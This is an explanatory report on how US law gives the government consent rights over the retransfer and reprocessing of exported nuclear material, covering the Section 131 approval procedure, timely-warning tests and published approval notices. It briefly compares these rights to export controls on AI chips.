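# US consent rights over the retransfer and reprocessing of nuclear material, and whether they could work for AI chips

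## What does it mean for a supplier to keep consent rights over nuclear material?

When the United States exports a nuclear reactor or reactor fuel, the buyer's government first promises to ask for US approval before certain things are done with the material, such as sending it to another country or chemically treating the used fuel to extract plutonium. Each promise gives the United States a consent right, which is a supplier's right, written into an agreement, to approve or refuse a later use or transfer of what it supplied. The promises are in "123 agreements", named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires one before any significant US nuclear export. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*, last updated in July 2025, lists 26 in force, covering 50 countries as well as Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects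 civil nuclear programmes.

### One batch of fuel

To see what the rights cover, suppose a Japanese power company buys 20 tonnes of uranium enriched in the United States, roughly a year's supply for one large reactor. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily and keeps a chain reaction going. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors. Weapons designers want about 90 percent, and US law applies stricter rules to uranium enriched above 20 percent.

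The batch leaves the United States under an export licence. A Japanese factory then presses the uranium into pellets and seals them in metal rods, which requires no further American approval. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act restricts altering nuclear material "in form or content" only if it is plutonium, uranium-233 (another isotope that works in bombs), highly enriched uranium, or material that has already been in a reactor. Fresh low-enriched uranium is none of these. The company would need American approval to enrich the uranium further or to use a fuel factory in a third country.

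The fuel then spends several years in the reactor, which also needs no US approval. During that time, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The spent fuel that comes out is still mostly uranium, mixed with intensely radioactive waste products and about 1 percent plutonium, which comes to some 200 kilograms for this batch. The company can leave the spent fuel in the pool beside the reactor without US approval. It does need approval to cut up a rod in a laboratory, because the material is now irradiated and cutting it up alters its form.

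Now suppose the company wants to use the plutonium in its spent fuel as new fuel. Sending the spent fuel to a plant in Britain is a retransfer (the movement of supplied items, or of material produced with them, from the original recipient to another country), and that needs US consent. Reprocessing also needs US consent. In this step, the plant chops up the rods, dissolves the fuel in acid and separates the plutonium and leftover uranium from the waste. The plutonium may then be stored only in a facility that the United States has approved. Shipping it home to Japan is a second retransfer, and Section 131 of the Act, which sets the procedure for all these approvals, has special rules for any such shipment above 500 grams. The company also needs approval to make the plutonium into new fuel rods, because that changes its form.

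The first approval under Section 131 was for an August 1978 request to move spent fuel from Japan to the United Kingdom for reprocessing, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a Congressional Research Service primer. Returning the separated plutonium by sea required its own approval. The United States considered such requests one at a time until 1988, when it agreed to approve them in advance for thirty years.

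### Why separated plutonium is the main worry

Spent fuel is a poor target for theft because an assembly fresh from the reactor gives off enough radiation to kill an unshielded person beside it within minutes. Nobody can make a bomb from the plutonium inside until someone with a heavily shielded chemical plant has separated it from the rest of the fuel. Reprocessing does this, leaving plutonium as a metal or powder that people can handle with modest protection and carry in small containers.

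GAO's *B-230201* (1988), a legal opinion on the Japanese agreement by Congress's audit office, notes that plutonium from a reprocessing plant is already "of weapons usable quality", whereas the low-enriched uranium in most reactors would need much more enrichment to make a weapon. IAEA inspectors plan around a figure of eight kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb, including manufacturing losses, so the 200 kilograms in the example would be enough for about 25 bombs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), an audit of US material abroad, cites international guidelines on protection against theft that recommend the strictest protection for as little as two kilograms of separated plutonium.

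How quickly a government could build a weapon matters at least as much as how much nuclear material it has. A government that has only spent fuel must first build or divert a reprocessing plant, which other countries have some chance of noticing. A government that already has separated plutonium can skip this step, which is the slowest and most visible one. This is why Section 131 emphasizes how much warning of a diversion the United States would get.

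### How the obligation reaches material the United States never shipped

The United States exported no plutonium in this example. Its rights over the 200 kilograms come from the phrase "produced through the use of", which recurs in Section 123. The guarantees cover both what the United States transfers and the special nuclear material (mostly plutonium and enriched uranium) that the recipient makes with it. US agencies call all of this "US-obligated" material. GAO reported in 2011 that tens of thousands of kilograms of US-obligated plutonium had built up overseas in spent fuel.

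The obligation can attach through the fuel or through the reactor. If the Japanese company had loaded Russian fuel into an American-built reactor, the plutonium would still be US-obligated. American fuel in a Russian-built reactor has the same result. Things get harder when a foreign-built reactor burns a mixture, and here agreements need a rule of arithmetic. The US-British agreement, in force since the end of 2020 and printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018), settles it by proportion:

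obligated plutonium = total plutonium produced × (US-supplied material used ÷ all material used)

If 5 of the 20 tonnes came from the United States, the consent rights would cover a quarter of the plutonium, or 50 kilograms. The same ratio applies again when that plutonium goes back into a reactor and produces more. But if the plutonium was made with supplied equipment, the ratio does not apply and the rights cover all 200 kilograms. "Equipment" in this agreement means a whole reactor or certain major parts, including the pressure vessel and the primary coolant pump. On a literal reading, one American pump could bring everything the reactor makes under the consent rights, provided the British authorities had confirmed in writing that the pump was imported under the agreement.

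Once a plant has mixed uranium from different countries, no instrument can tell which atoms came from where, so obligations are tracked in accounts. If a plant holds 100 tonnes and 30 of them are US-obligated, US conditions apply to 30 tonnes, and no one has to identify which 30. Governments can also exchange obligations between two stocks on paper without moving the material. One kilogram may carry the conditions of several suppliers, for example Australia as the miner and the United States as the enricher. For such cases, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's text lets the two governments agree that another supplier with equivalent rights will exercise them.

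These accounting rules also restrict the United States. It produces tritium for its nuclear weapons using only reactor fuel that carries no peaceful-use promise to a foreign country. GAO explains that this excludes uranium enriched with foreign technology under such a promise, even if the uranium itself carries none. In a separate review, GAO warned that the Energy Department could not tell when its stock of unobligated uranium was running too low to correct a negative balance in the accounts. Such a shortage would put the country at risk of breaking its agreements.

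An ordinary 123 agreement gives Washington no say over plutonium produced in a partner's reactor if neither the uranium nor the reactor nor any relevant technology came from the United States. This is true even if the two governments are friendly and the agreement covers a lot of other material. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* notes that a partner may still buy enrichment or reprocessing technology elsewhere and use it on material from elsewhere. This gap is large because a country with several suppliers can keep its American fuel in storage and reprocess the rest.

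The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement that apply to all nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction, whatever their origin, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Details*. Few other countries have accepted such broad limits, and the agreement now proposed with Saudi Arabia includes a path to a Saudi enrichment programme, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

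### The nine guarantees

A 123 agreement is a framework that does not oblige the United States to sell anything, and the nuclear-security organisation NTI notes that it authorises no particular shipment. The State Department negotiates the agreement with the Energy Department's technical help and concurrence. The President then sends it to Congress with a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, in which the State Department judges whether the safeguards and peaceful-use promises are adequate. An agreement that meets all the statutory requirements can take effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. If the President has exempted the partner from any requirement, Congress must vote to approve it.

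Those requirements are nine numbered items in Section 123, and only three of them create consent rights in the sense used here:

- **Retransfer (item 5).** The partner will not pass supplied material or facilities, or special nuclear material produced with them, to unauthorised persons or beyond its own jurisdiction without US consent.
- **Reprocessing and enrichment (item 7).** The partner will not reprocess or enrich obligated material without prior US approval, and will not otherwise alter the sensitive kinds.
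- **Storage (item 8).** The partner will keep separated plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium only in facilities that the United States has approved in advance.

Most of the others are conditions that apply continuously, without any later request. The partner must keep safeguards (IAEA accounting, inspection and surveillance) on what it receives for as long as it holds it, and a country without nuclear weapons must accept them on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The partner must not use the material for explosives or any military purpose, and must guard it adequately. Item 9 extends the whole list to plants that the partner builds with sensitive American know-how.

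A supplier can give programmatic consent, which approves a defined set of activities in advance instead of case by case. In the US-British agreement, the first paragraph of Article 7 forbids reprocessing without written agreement, and the second grants that agreement for facilities listed in an annex, which for Britain means the Sellafield plant. To suspend this consent, a government must first hold cabinet-level talks and must have objective evidence of a serious security threat or a significant increase in proliferation risk. The supplier keeps its consent right, but it has to justify stopping reprocessing, instead of the other country having to justify doing it.

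Consent rights also outlast the agreements that create them. The agreement with Thailand runs for 30 years, and either side can end it on a year's notice. But its key controls continue for as long as the material or equipment stays under the partner's jurisdiction, or until both governments agree that it has no further nuclear use, according to the President's message in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation between the Government of the United States of America* (2025). The controls on plutonium could therefore last a very long time.

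### What stands behind a refusal

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues an export licence for the first shipment, and the consent right covers what happens to the material afterwards. The Commission may not license an export unless the recipient has agreed that retransfer and reprocessing require US approval.

Refusing an export licence is much easier to enforce than refusing a reprocessing request. If the Commission refuses a licence, the fuel stays in the United States, but when the Energy Department refuses a reprocessing request, the spent fuel is already in the other country, and the refusal holds only if that country keeps its word. If it does not, the main sanction is the loss of future supply. Kerr and Nikitin note that the Act requires the United States to halt nuclear exports to any country that the President finds has materially violated its agreement, though the President can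 waive the halt unless Congress enacts a resolution against the waiver. The threat of losing supply matters much more to a country that still needs American fuel or parts than to one with other suppliers.

Item 4 of the nine gives the United States the right to demand the material back, including any plutonium made with it. The right applies only if the partner explodes a nuclear device or terminates or abrogates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, so unapproved reprocessing does not trigger it. Section 123 does not require the clause in agreements with nuclear-weapon states, but the British agreement includes a version that gives both governments this right. They must consult first, and the one that takes the items back must pay their fair market value. In practice, a demand for return would also need the cooperation of a government that had just broken a more serious commitment.

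Officials now face a similar problem with AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. A chip can leave the United States legally and then change hands, or be used remotely by a customer who could never have bought it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote use. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that customers could use data centers in third countries to get round the restrictions on shipping the hardware. Morrison Foerster's legal summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement controls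 what happens to the chips after they are sold, as nuclear suppliers have tried to do with their own exports for decades.

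## What must happen under Section 131 before the Energy Department can approve a request?

A partner that signs a 123 agreement promises to ask the United States before it reprocesses or retransfers US-obligated material. Under Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act, codified as *Subsequent arrangements*, the Secretary of Energy decides whether to approve the request but needs the Secretary of State's agreement. The Secretary of Energy must then publish the proposed approval and wait 15 days. Requests that involve reprocessing, or more than 500 grams of separated plutonium, also go to two committees of Congress. Some of these must pass a test of how much warning the United States would get if a government diverted the material.

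### Why Congress added the section

Congress added Section 131 in March 1978, as part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. Four years earlier, India had exploded a nuclear device using technology and material that other countries had supplied for peaceful use. *United States Nuclear Export Controls* (McManus and Marshall, 1980) traces the stricter law to that test and to later attempts by other countries to buy sensitive plants. In 1975, for example, Brazil arranged to get enrichment and reprocessing facilities from West Germany.

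Officials also worried about plutonium becoming an everyday fuel. Japan and several European countries wanted to separate plutonium from their spent fuel and burn it in ordinary reactors or in breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they use. Presidents Ford and Carter adopted policies against fuels that could also be used in bombs. In April 1977, Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely.

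The 1978 Act also had the competing aim of reassuring foreign customers, who doubted that the United States would keep supplying them. Congress made it policy to confirm the country's reliability, partly through "timely processing" of requests for subsequent arrangements. Section 131 promises timely consideration of reprocessing requests and directs officials to try to move faster when the terms are already in an agreement that Congress has reviewed. It also states that it is not intended to prohibit foreign reprocessing of American fuel "permanently or unconditionally". But it sets no deadline for the Energy Department to answer a request.

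### The seven kinds of subsequent arrangement

A subsequent arrangement is something that a US agency enters into with another country or group of countries. A purely private contract between an American fuel company and a Japanese utility is not one, and Section 131 exempts agreements on military nuclear cooperation. The statute lists seven kinds:

- contracts to supply nuclear materials and equipment
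- approvals for a recipient to transfer nuclear material, a nuclear facility or nuclear technology, where the 123 agreement requires approval
- authorisations to distribute materials and equipment outside the usual export-licensing procedures, such as small shipments from government stocks
- arrangements for physical security
- arrangements for the storage or disposition of spent fuel
- arrangements for applying safeguards
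- any other arrangement that the President finds important for preventing proliferation

An executive order of May 1978 handed the President's role in the last item to the Secretary of Energy.

This list omits reprocessing, although much of the section is about it. A later subsection does regulate any subsequent arrangement "for the reprocessing of" US-obligated material, and in practice approvals to reprocess have always gone through Section 131.

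Some retransfers no longer need a separate approval. American enriched uranium is often made into pellets in one country and assembled into fuel in another. Until 1980, the transfer to the second country could require its own subsequent arrangement, even if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about it when it licensed the export. According to GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), the executive branch then stopped requiring a second approval for any retransfer foreseen in the export licence. GAO thought the change was sensible and did not weaken security.

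### The ordinary procedure

The Energy Department receives the request, or starts the process itself, and circulates it to the Departments of State, Defense and Commerce and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Section 131 requires written procedures with deadlines for collecting the agencies' views and a way to settle disagreements. McManus and Marshall describe the original 1978 procedures, which gave the agencies 15 days to provide preliminary views, the Energy Department another 15 to draft a proposed arrangement, and the agencies 20 more to comment on the draft in writing. The Federal Register's *Amendment to Procedures Established Pursuant to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (2016) records that the agencies have amended the procedures several times since, so these deadlines may have changed.

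The Secretary of State must concur in any approval and can therefore block it. The Secretary of Energy must also consult the Defense Department and the Commission, but can lawfully approve a request over their objections. Under the 1978 procedures, an agency that disagreed could take the matter to an interagency group under the National Security Council, and from there as high as the President, so a determined agency could cause a lot of delay even without a veto.

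The State Department also has "the leading role" in policy negotiations with partner governments over spent-fuel storage and retransfer approvals. The Energy Department then makes the formal decision. The Secretary of Energy rarely needs to make it personally, because the authority can be delegated. In one Federal Register notice, the signing official makes the required finding under Section 131 authority "as delegated".

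The Energy Department must determine in writing that the subsequent arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security". Section 131 does not define "inimical" or list any factors to weigh. The standard is lower than the one for a 123 agreement itself, which the President must determine will promote the common defense and pose no unreasonable risk to it.

The Energy Department publishes the finding in the Federal Register with a notice of the proposed arrangement, which cannot take effect for at least 15 days after that. Section 131 does not provide for public comment during this period. Other legal requirements still apply, so a subsequent arrangement does not replace any export licence that is needed.

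#### The proliferation assessment

The State Department must also write an unclassified Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement if any one of the Secretaries of State, Energy and Defense, or the Commission, thinks a proposed arrangement "might significantly contribute to proliferation". The statement covers much the same ground as the one for a new 123 agreement.

This duty is stricter than it was in 1978. Originally, only the director of the now-abolished Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could decide that an arrangement raised the concern, and the director could then choose whether to prepare a statement. When Congress moved the agency's functions to the State Department in 1998, it gave four officials or bodies the power to trigger an assessment and made the assessment mandatory by changing "may" to "shall".

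The State Department has 60 days after receiving the proposed arrangement to provide the statement. During that time the Energy Department may not enter into the arrangement, and it may not publish the notice until it receives the statement or the time runs out, whichever comes first. Kerr and Nikitin describe a stricter rule, under which the Secretary of Energy may not act before receiving the statement. Under the statute's wording, however, a late statement does not block the notice indefinitely. The difference matters little in practice, because the State Department could get more time by withholding its concurrence. It can also extend its deadline by up to 60 days without going to the President, provided it notifies the two foreign affairs committees and explains why.

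A separate provision of the 1978 Act bars courts from ordering the State Department to prepare an assessment and from reviewing whether an assessment is adequate. An outside group that thought an assessment was careless would have to persuade Congress or the agencies to act.

If every agency had used all its time under the 1978 procedures, and the Energy Department had then published the notice at once, an ordinary approval could have taken effect about 65 days after the request (15 + 15 + 20 + 15). An approval that needed an assessment would have taken about 105 days, because the 60 days start when the draft goes out on day 30 and the 15-day notice period follows them. These figures exclude the time officials spend negotiating with the partner or arguing with each other.

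### The stricter track for reprocessing and separated plutonium

Section 131 adds requirements for three kinds of approval: sending US-obligated material to a third country for reprocessing, reprocessing it anywhere, and later retransferring more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium. The requirements would apply to the Japanese company with 20 tonnes of spent fuel when it sent the fuel to Britain, and again when it brought the 200 kilograms of plutonium home. The 500-gram threshold is one four-hundredth of that plutonium and exempts very little other than laboratory samples.

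For all three, the Secretary of Energy must send a report with the reasons for the approval to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The Secretary must then wait for 15 days of continuous session, which can take much longer than 15 calendar days. Kerr and Nikitin explain that weekends count, but days when either chamber has adjourned for more than three days under a concurrent resolution do not. If Congress adjourns for good at the end of its final session before the 15 days are up, the count starts again from zero when the new Congress meets.

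An emergency exception shortens the wait to 15 calendar days. The statute lets the President decide whether unforeseen circumstances require it, but the 1978 executive order also delegated that decision to the Secretary of Energy. A Secretary who wants to approve a request can therefore also decide that it is too urgent for the normal wait.

#### The "significant increase" test

Some requests also face a test of substance. The Secretaries of Energy and State must both judge that the reprocessing or retransfer "will not result in a significant increase of the ..." over the risk that exists when the partner asks. How strongly the test binds them depends on where the reprocessing takes place:

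| Request | Report and 15 days of session | Duty under the risk test |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing in a plant with no record before 10 March 1978 | Yes | No approval unless the test is met |
| More than 500 g of plutonium from such a plant, going to a country without nuclear weapons | Yes | No approval unless the test is met |
| Reprocessing in a plant with a record before that date | Yes | "Attempt to ensure" comparable conditions |
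| More than 500 g of plutonium from an older plant, going to a country without nuclear weapons | Yes | "Attempt to ensure" comparable conditions |
| More than 500 g of plutonium going to a nuclear-weapon state | Yes | None |

A plant has the necessary record if it had already processed fuel from power reactors by 10 March 1978, the day the Act became law, or if the United States had already approved it for that purpose. The legal standard for plutonium depends on which plant separated it, so two identical canisters arriving in the same Japanese port could be subject to different standards because one came from an older plant.

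Because the test compares the added risk with the existing risk, it is, read literally, easiest to pass where the stockpile is already largest. A country that already holds several tonnes of separated plutonium can argue that a few hundred kilograms more will hardly change the risk, but a country that holds none can't make that argument.

#### Why older plants got easier terms

The 1978 cut-off may reflect the politics of the time, though the statute gives no reason for it. When Carter deferred American reprocessing in 1977, he said, "We are not trying to impose our will" on countries such as Japan, France, Britain and Germany that already had plants in operation. He hoped that countries without the capability would not acquire it. Section 131 likewise sets a firm rule for new plants and a softer one for those that allies had already built.

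A firm rule would also have hurt a large business. GAO cited an estimate that European reprocessing contracts, including transport, would be worth almost $3 billion over the following decade. The work went to two close allies, France and Britain. Japan had a prototype plant at Tokai Mura. In September 1977, six months before the Act, the United States had approved the reprocessing of 99 tonnes of spent fuel there, which was apparently enough for Tokai Mura to count as one of the older plants.

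GAO read the section differently in 1981, writing that "common standards clearly apply" to old and new plants. GAO is right about the content of the standard, since conditions at an older plant are supposed to be comparable to those that would satisfy the test for a new one. But the Secretary "may not" approve a request involving a new plant unless it meets the test, while for an older plant the Secretary must only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions and can still approve the request if that attempt fails.

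#### What officials did with the discretion

By February 1981 the executive branch had approved 22 requests from Japan, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland to send spent fuel to Britain and France, without applying the hardest part of the test. The Energy Department expected the reprocessing plants to recover 3,498 kilograms of plutonium from the fuel. None of the approvals allowed the plutonium to leave the plants without another approval. GAO observed that, since Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, the executive branch had put off deciding whether the plutonium could safely go to countries that did not.

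The executive branch also imposed conditions that are not in Section 131. It treated reprocessing as a "last resort", in the words of a State Department official. A country generally had to show that it was running out of room for spent fuel and had tried to expand its storage. The executive branch could approve requests under contracts from before April 1977 without that showing, but only if approval would directly further major non-proliferation objectives.

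GAO recommended dropping the storage condition while keeping the statutory tests and case-by-case consent. It argued that a utility has to choose its fuel supplier years before its storage pools fill up, so an answer that comes only when they are nearly full comes too late. This objection is strong, because a supplier that won't say in advance what it will allow gives its customers a reason to buy elsewhere. According to GAO, European governments also widely saw the policy as an attempt by the United States to impose its views on reprocessing, despite Carter's assurance.

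### What Congress can do

An ordinary approval needs only the Federal Register notice and the 15-day wait, and Section 131 does not require a separate report to Congress. On the stricter track, the two committees get a report and some time to object, but neither votes, and the approval goes ahead if Congress does nothing. To block an approval against the President's wishes, Congress would have to pass a law and override a veto. Kerr and Nikitin's primer is therefore misleading when it describes subsequent arrangements as necessary for cooperation "requiring additional congressional approval".

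There are exceptions. If the United States commits to storing or disposing of a foreign power reactor's spent fuel on US soil, the President must normally submit the commitment, or a general plan covering it, to Congress for 60 days of continuous session. The two chambers can reject it by concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature. Discussing another part of the Act, Kerr and Nikitin note that this use of concurrent resolutions has arguably been unconstitutional since a 1983 Supreme Court decision. Congress also set up a separate review for arrangements with India.

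The United States had proposed to take limited quantities of foreign spent fuel, to give partners somewhere to put it instead of reprocessing it. The rule on foreign spent fuel made this harder to offer. Three years after the Act, GAO found that the government had done so little to carry out the offer that it should either do so or withdraw it.

### How much warning is timely?

The two Secretaries must give "foremost consideration" to timely warning when they apply the "significant increase" test. They ask whether the United States would learn of a diversion "well in advance" of when a country without nuclear weapons could turn the material into an explosive device. The statute sets no number of days. The closest figure comes from the IAEA, which needs one to decide how often its inspectors should visit.

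The calculation is a subtraction:

warning = time needed to make the weapon − time taken to discover the diversion

For the first term, the latest edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives estimates of conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. Inspectors plan around eight kilograms of plutonium, which the IAEA calls a "significant quantity". In spent fuel, that much plutonium is spread through roughly 800 kilograms of material. Once separated and stored as oxide powder, it weighs about nine kilograms, which one person could carry.

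For the second term, the IAEA's 2001 edition gives target detection times, which inspectors use to decide how often to check that nobody has removed a significant quantity at once. The last column below assumes that discovery takes the full target time and counts a month as 30 days.

| Material | Conversion time | Target detection time | Warning in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month | Parts finished 20 to 23 days before discovery |
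| Plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month | Parts finished 9 to 23 days before discovery |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months | Parts finished up to 2 months before discovery |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year | Parts finished up to 9 months before discovery |

On these figures, inspectors would get no warning in the worst case, whatever the material. In the average case, where a diversion happens midway between two inspections, spent fuel could give more warning than oxide. Inspectors would discover missing oxide after about 15 days, when the parts could be anywhere from eight days past completion to six days short of it. They would discover missing spent fuel after about 45 days, which could leave as much as six weeks before the parts were finished.

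#### The assumptions behind the numbers

The table greatly understates the gap between spent fuel and separated plutonium, because the IAEA deliberately assumes the worst about the country. Its conversion times assume that the country already has all the plants it needs, has tested its processes with dummy parts, and has built the rest of the bomb. For spent fuel, the IAEA therefore assumes that a secret reprocessing plant is ready to run, although building one would take far longer than three months. A country with plutonium oxide needs only the smaller facilities that turn powder into metal and shape it. The case for controlling reprocessing depends mostly on this difference in what a country would have to build.

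Other assumptions make the table too pessimistic. Conversion time excludes moving the material to the secret plant and assembling the weapon, but the period that matters under Section 131 ends with a finished explosive device. The target detection times are maximums, and inspectors can shorten them by working in a plant continuously or by watching the plutonium store with cameras and seals. At a large reprocessing plant, such monitoring is the only realistic way to get warning within days. Section 131 refers to warning "to the United States", so American intelligence counts as well as IAEA inspection.

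Some of the errors are in the opposite direction. The 2001 glossary allows longer detection times in a country where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. This is a reasonable use of inspectors' time, but it means that inspections give less warning in the most trusted countries. Detection is also uncertain. Where inspectors rely on accounting for material, the 2001 edition defines a "high" detection probability as 90 percent and a "low" one as 20 percent. A government could also take the plutonium slowly, whereas the one-month target is for sudden removals. Taking about 150 grams a week would add up to 8 kilograms in a year.

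The IAEA's figure of eight kilograms may be too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, of the plutonium needed for a 20-kiloton bomb, about the size of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. A country with low technical skill would need 6 kilograms, and a highly skilled one would need 3. The Center points out that much smaller quantities could also change the conversion times. The IAEA's figure allows for manufacturing losses, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it for a skilled country.

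If timely warning means that routine periodic inspection must reveal a theft of separated plutonium well before the plutonium can be made into a bomb, hardly any retransfer of plutonium to a country without nuclear weapons could pass. Officials who want to approve one can point to continuous surveillance and other sources of warning, or to the wording of the statute, which makes timely warning the foremost consideration "among all the factors" but not the only one. A retransfer to a trusted ally with a good record might then pass despite short warning. The same argument came up, with much higher stakes, when the United States considered giving Japan consent for thirty years at once.

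### Protection against theft

Timely warning addresses the risk that a government will divert its own material, while Section 133 of the Act addresses theft and terrorism. Congress added Section 133 in 1986, in the same law as the U.S. Code's *Authority to suspend nuclear cooperation*, which lets the President suspend cooperation with countries that have not ratified the treaty on protecting nuclear material. Section 133 applies to export licences and Section 131 approvals for shipments of more than 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium enriched above 20 percent.

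Congress cut the uranium limit from 20 kilograms to 5 in 1994, in a law that was due to expire later. Notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress repealed the expiry clause in 1996, so the limit is still 5 kilograms. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954), a compilation of the Act as amended up to 2024, still lists 20 kilograms, with a footnote.

The Energy Department must consult the Defense Department about every subsequent arrangement. For these larger transfers, it must also ask whether the guards, vehicles and other protection will be adequate to deter theft, sabotage and terrorism on the way. If the Secretary of Defense sees a genuine terrorist threat, the Secretary must give the Energy Department a written assessment of the risk and a list of the improvements needed. Section 133 does not require the Energy Department to make those improvements a condition of its approval.

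## How does a retransfer request work in practice?

A company that wants to send US-obligated material to another country fills in a short form. The request goes to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department. Officials there analyse it, consult the other agencies and publish a notice, usually only a few paragraphs long.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *§ 110.6 Retransfers* requires this authorisation for equipment as well as material. It exempts byproduct material (radioactive substances such as medical isotopes) and any shipment to a destination the Commission has already licensed. NNSA's Office of Nonproliferation and Arms Control processes the requests.

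### The form

The form is called the MB-10. A completed copy from March 1979 is in McGoldrick's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement Involving Spain* (1980), an Energy Department official's file on a request to send spent fuel from Spain to Britain. The current version may differ. On the 1979 form, the applicant had to state:

- who was sending the material and who would receive it
- the contract or order under which the sender first obtained it
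- the type of fuel, its identifying marks, and the grams of uranium, uranium-235 and plutonium in it
- where it was, when it would move, where it would go and what for

The sender also promised to report the actual shipping date and quantity within 30 days of the planned date. Both parties agreed that the material would then move from the sender's agreement with the United States to the receiver's. Because these agreements differ, a shipment can change which later uses need American approval.

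The Spanish request shows how officials dealt with that problem. The US agreement with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, required US approval before plutonium left the Community. To control the plutonium while it was inside the Community, the United States relied on Spain, which was not yet a member. The British plant was contractually required to follow its Spanish customer's instructions, and Spain agreed that any instruction to move or use the plutonium would need US approval.

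### How officials justified one approval

The request was to send 20 fuel assemblies from the José Cabrera power reactor to the Windscale plant in Britain for reprocessing. The assemblies contained 5,126 kilograms of uranium and 29 kilograms of plutonium. The officials first considered the storage condition and then the exception for contracts signed before April 1977.

With new racks, the utility would have room for about ten more years of spent fuel. The racks would raise the capacity of its storage pool from 92 assemblies to 310 by October 1980, two months before the planned shipment. With 40 spent assemblies already in the pool, one space taken up by special fuel and 69 kept free for an emergency, 200 spaces would remain, and the reactor discharged about 20 assemblies a year. McGoldrick's office concluded there was "virtually no justification" for approval on grounds of need.

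It recommended approval anyway, because the utility had signed its contract in July 1969, when the United States still regarded reprocessing as the normal way to deal with spent fuel. The officials had no copy of the contract, which the utility and the British company treated as confidential. The officials also hoped approval would help their talks with Spain, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was negotiating to put its remaining facilities under IAEA safeguards.

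The main analysis gives no estimate of timely warning in days or weeks. It relies on the two countries' records, the plant's location and the need for US consent before the plutonium could go anywhere else. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the shipment safe, but they reveal little about how quickly anyone would notice a diversion.

The draft went to five other agencies, which had 20 days to comment. Its conclusion was already written as if the State Department had concurred and the consultations had taken place, with a note that comments would be added later. The officials evidently did not expect the other agencies to change the outcome.

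### How long a decision takes

NNSA does not appear to publish processing times for retransfers, although it does for some other work by the office that handles them. NNSA's *FY 2018 Impact Report* (2019) records that the average time to approve exports of nuclear know-how fell by more than 40 percent in a year. The office reviews about 6,000 export licence applications a year for goods with both civil and weapons uses, and aimed to finish at least 80 percent of them within 25 days.

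In the Spanish case, the draft analysis was dated almost 15 months after the form. The request may have been waiting for part of that time, since the utility only needed an answer in time for a December 1980 shipment.

For later requests, the published dates cover only the period after an official signed the approval, not the time officials spent on the request before that. An official signed one approval on 23 September 2022, and it could take effect on 14 October at the earliest, 21 days later. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2015) was signed on 8 June but did not appear in the Federal Register until 2 July, so the wait from signing to taking effect was at least 39 days.

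### Three published notices

The table compares three Department of Energy notices: *Office of Nonproliferation Policy; Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2003), *Office of Arms Control and Nonproliferation; Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2006) and *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025).

| | 2003 | 2006 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Natural uranium hexafluoride | Five irradiated fuel rods | 186 spent fuel assemblies from a research reactor |
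| Quantity | 220,784 kg, of which 149,250 kg is uranium | 7,448 g of uranium and 85 g of plutonium | 425 kg of uranium, enriched to 11.22 percent, and 4 kg of plutonium |
| Sender | Cameco, Canada | Studsvik Nuclear, Sweden | Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation |
| Receiver | Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited | Institut for Energiteknikk, Norway | Orano's La Hague plant, France |
| Purpose | Enrichment, then use as fuel by Tokyo Electric Power | Examination, then return to Sweden for disposal | Reprocessing |
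| Agreements | Canada and Japan | Euratom and Norway | Australia and Euratom |
| Finding | Not inimical to the common defense and security | Not inimical | Not inimical, and no significant increase in proliferation risk |
| Earliest start | 25 July 2003 | 9 February 2006 | 23 May 2025, and after 15 days of continuous session |

Each notice cites two agreements because the material leaves one and enters the other.

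The 2003 shipment is the largest of the three and by far the least sensitive, because the uranium had not been enriched or put in a reactor. It was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, and after enrichment it would supply one large reactor for about a year. The shipment needed approval only because Cameco had obtained the uranium from an American company under a US export licence.

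The Norwegian institute wanted the five rods for neutron radiography, which works like an X-ray but uses neutrons to show the inside of the fuel. The 85 grams of plutonium were well below the 500-gram threshold and would stay inside the rods, so the ordinary procedure was enough. It is unclear from the notice whether the approval also covered the rods' return to Sweden.
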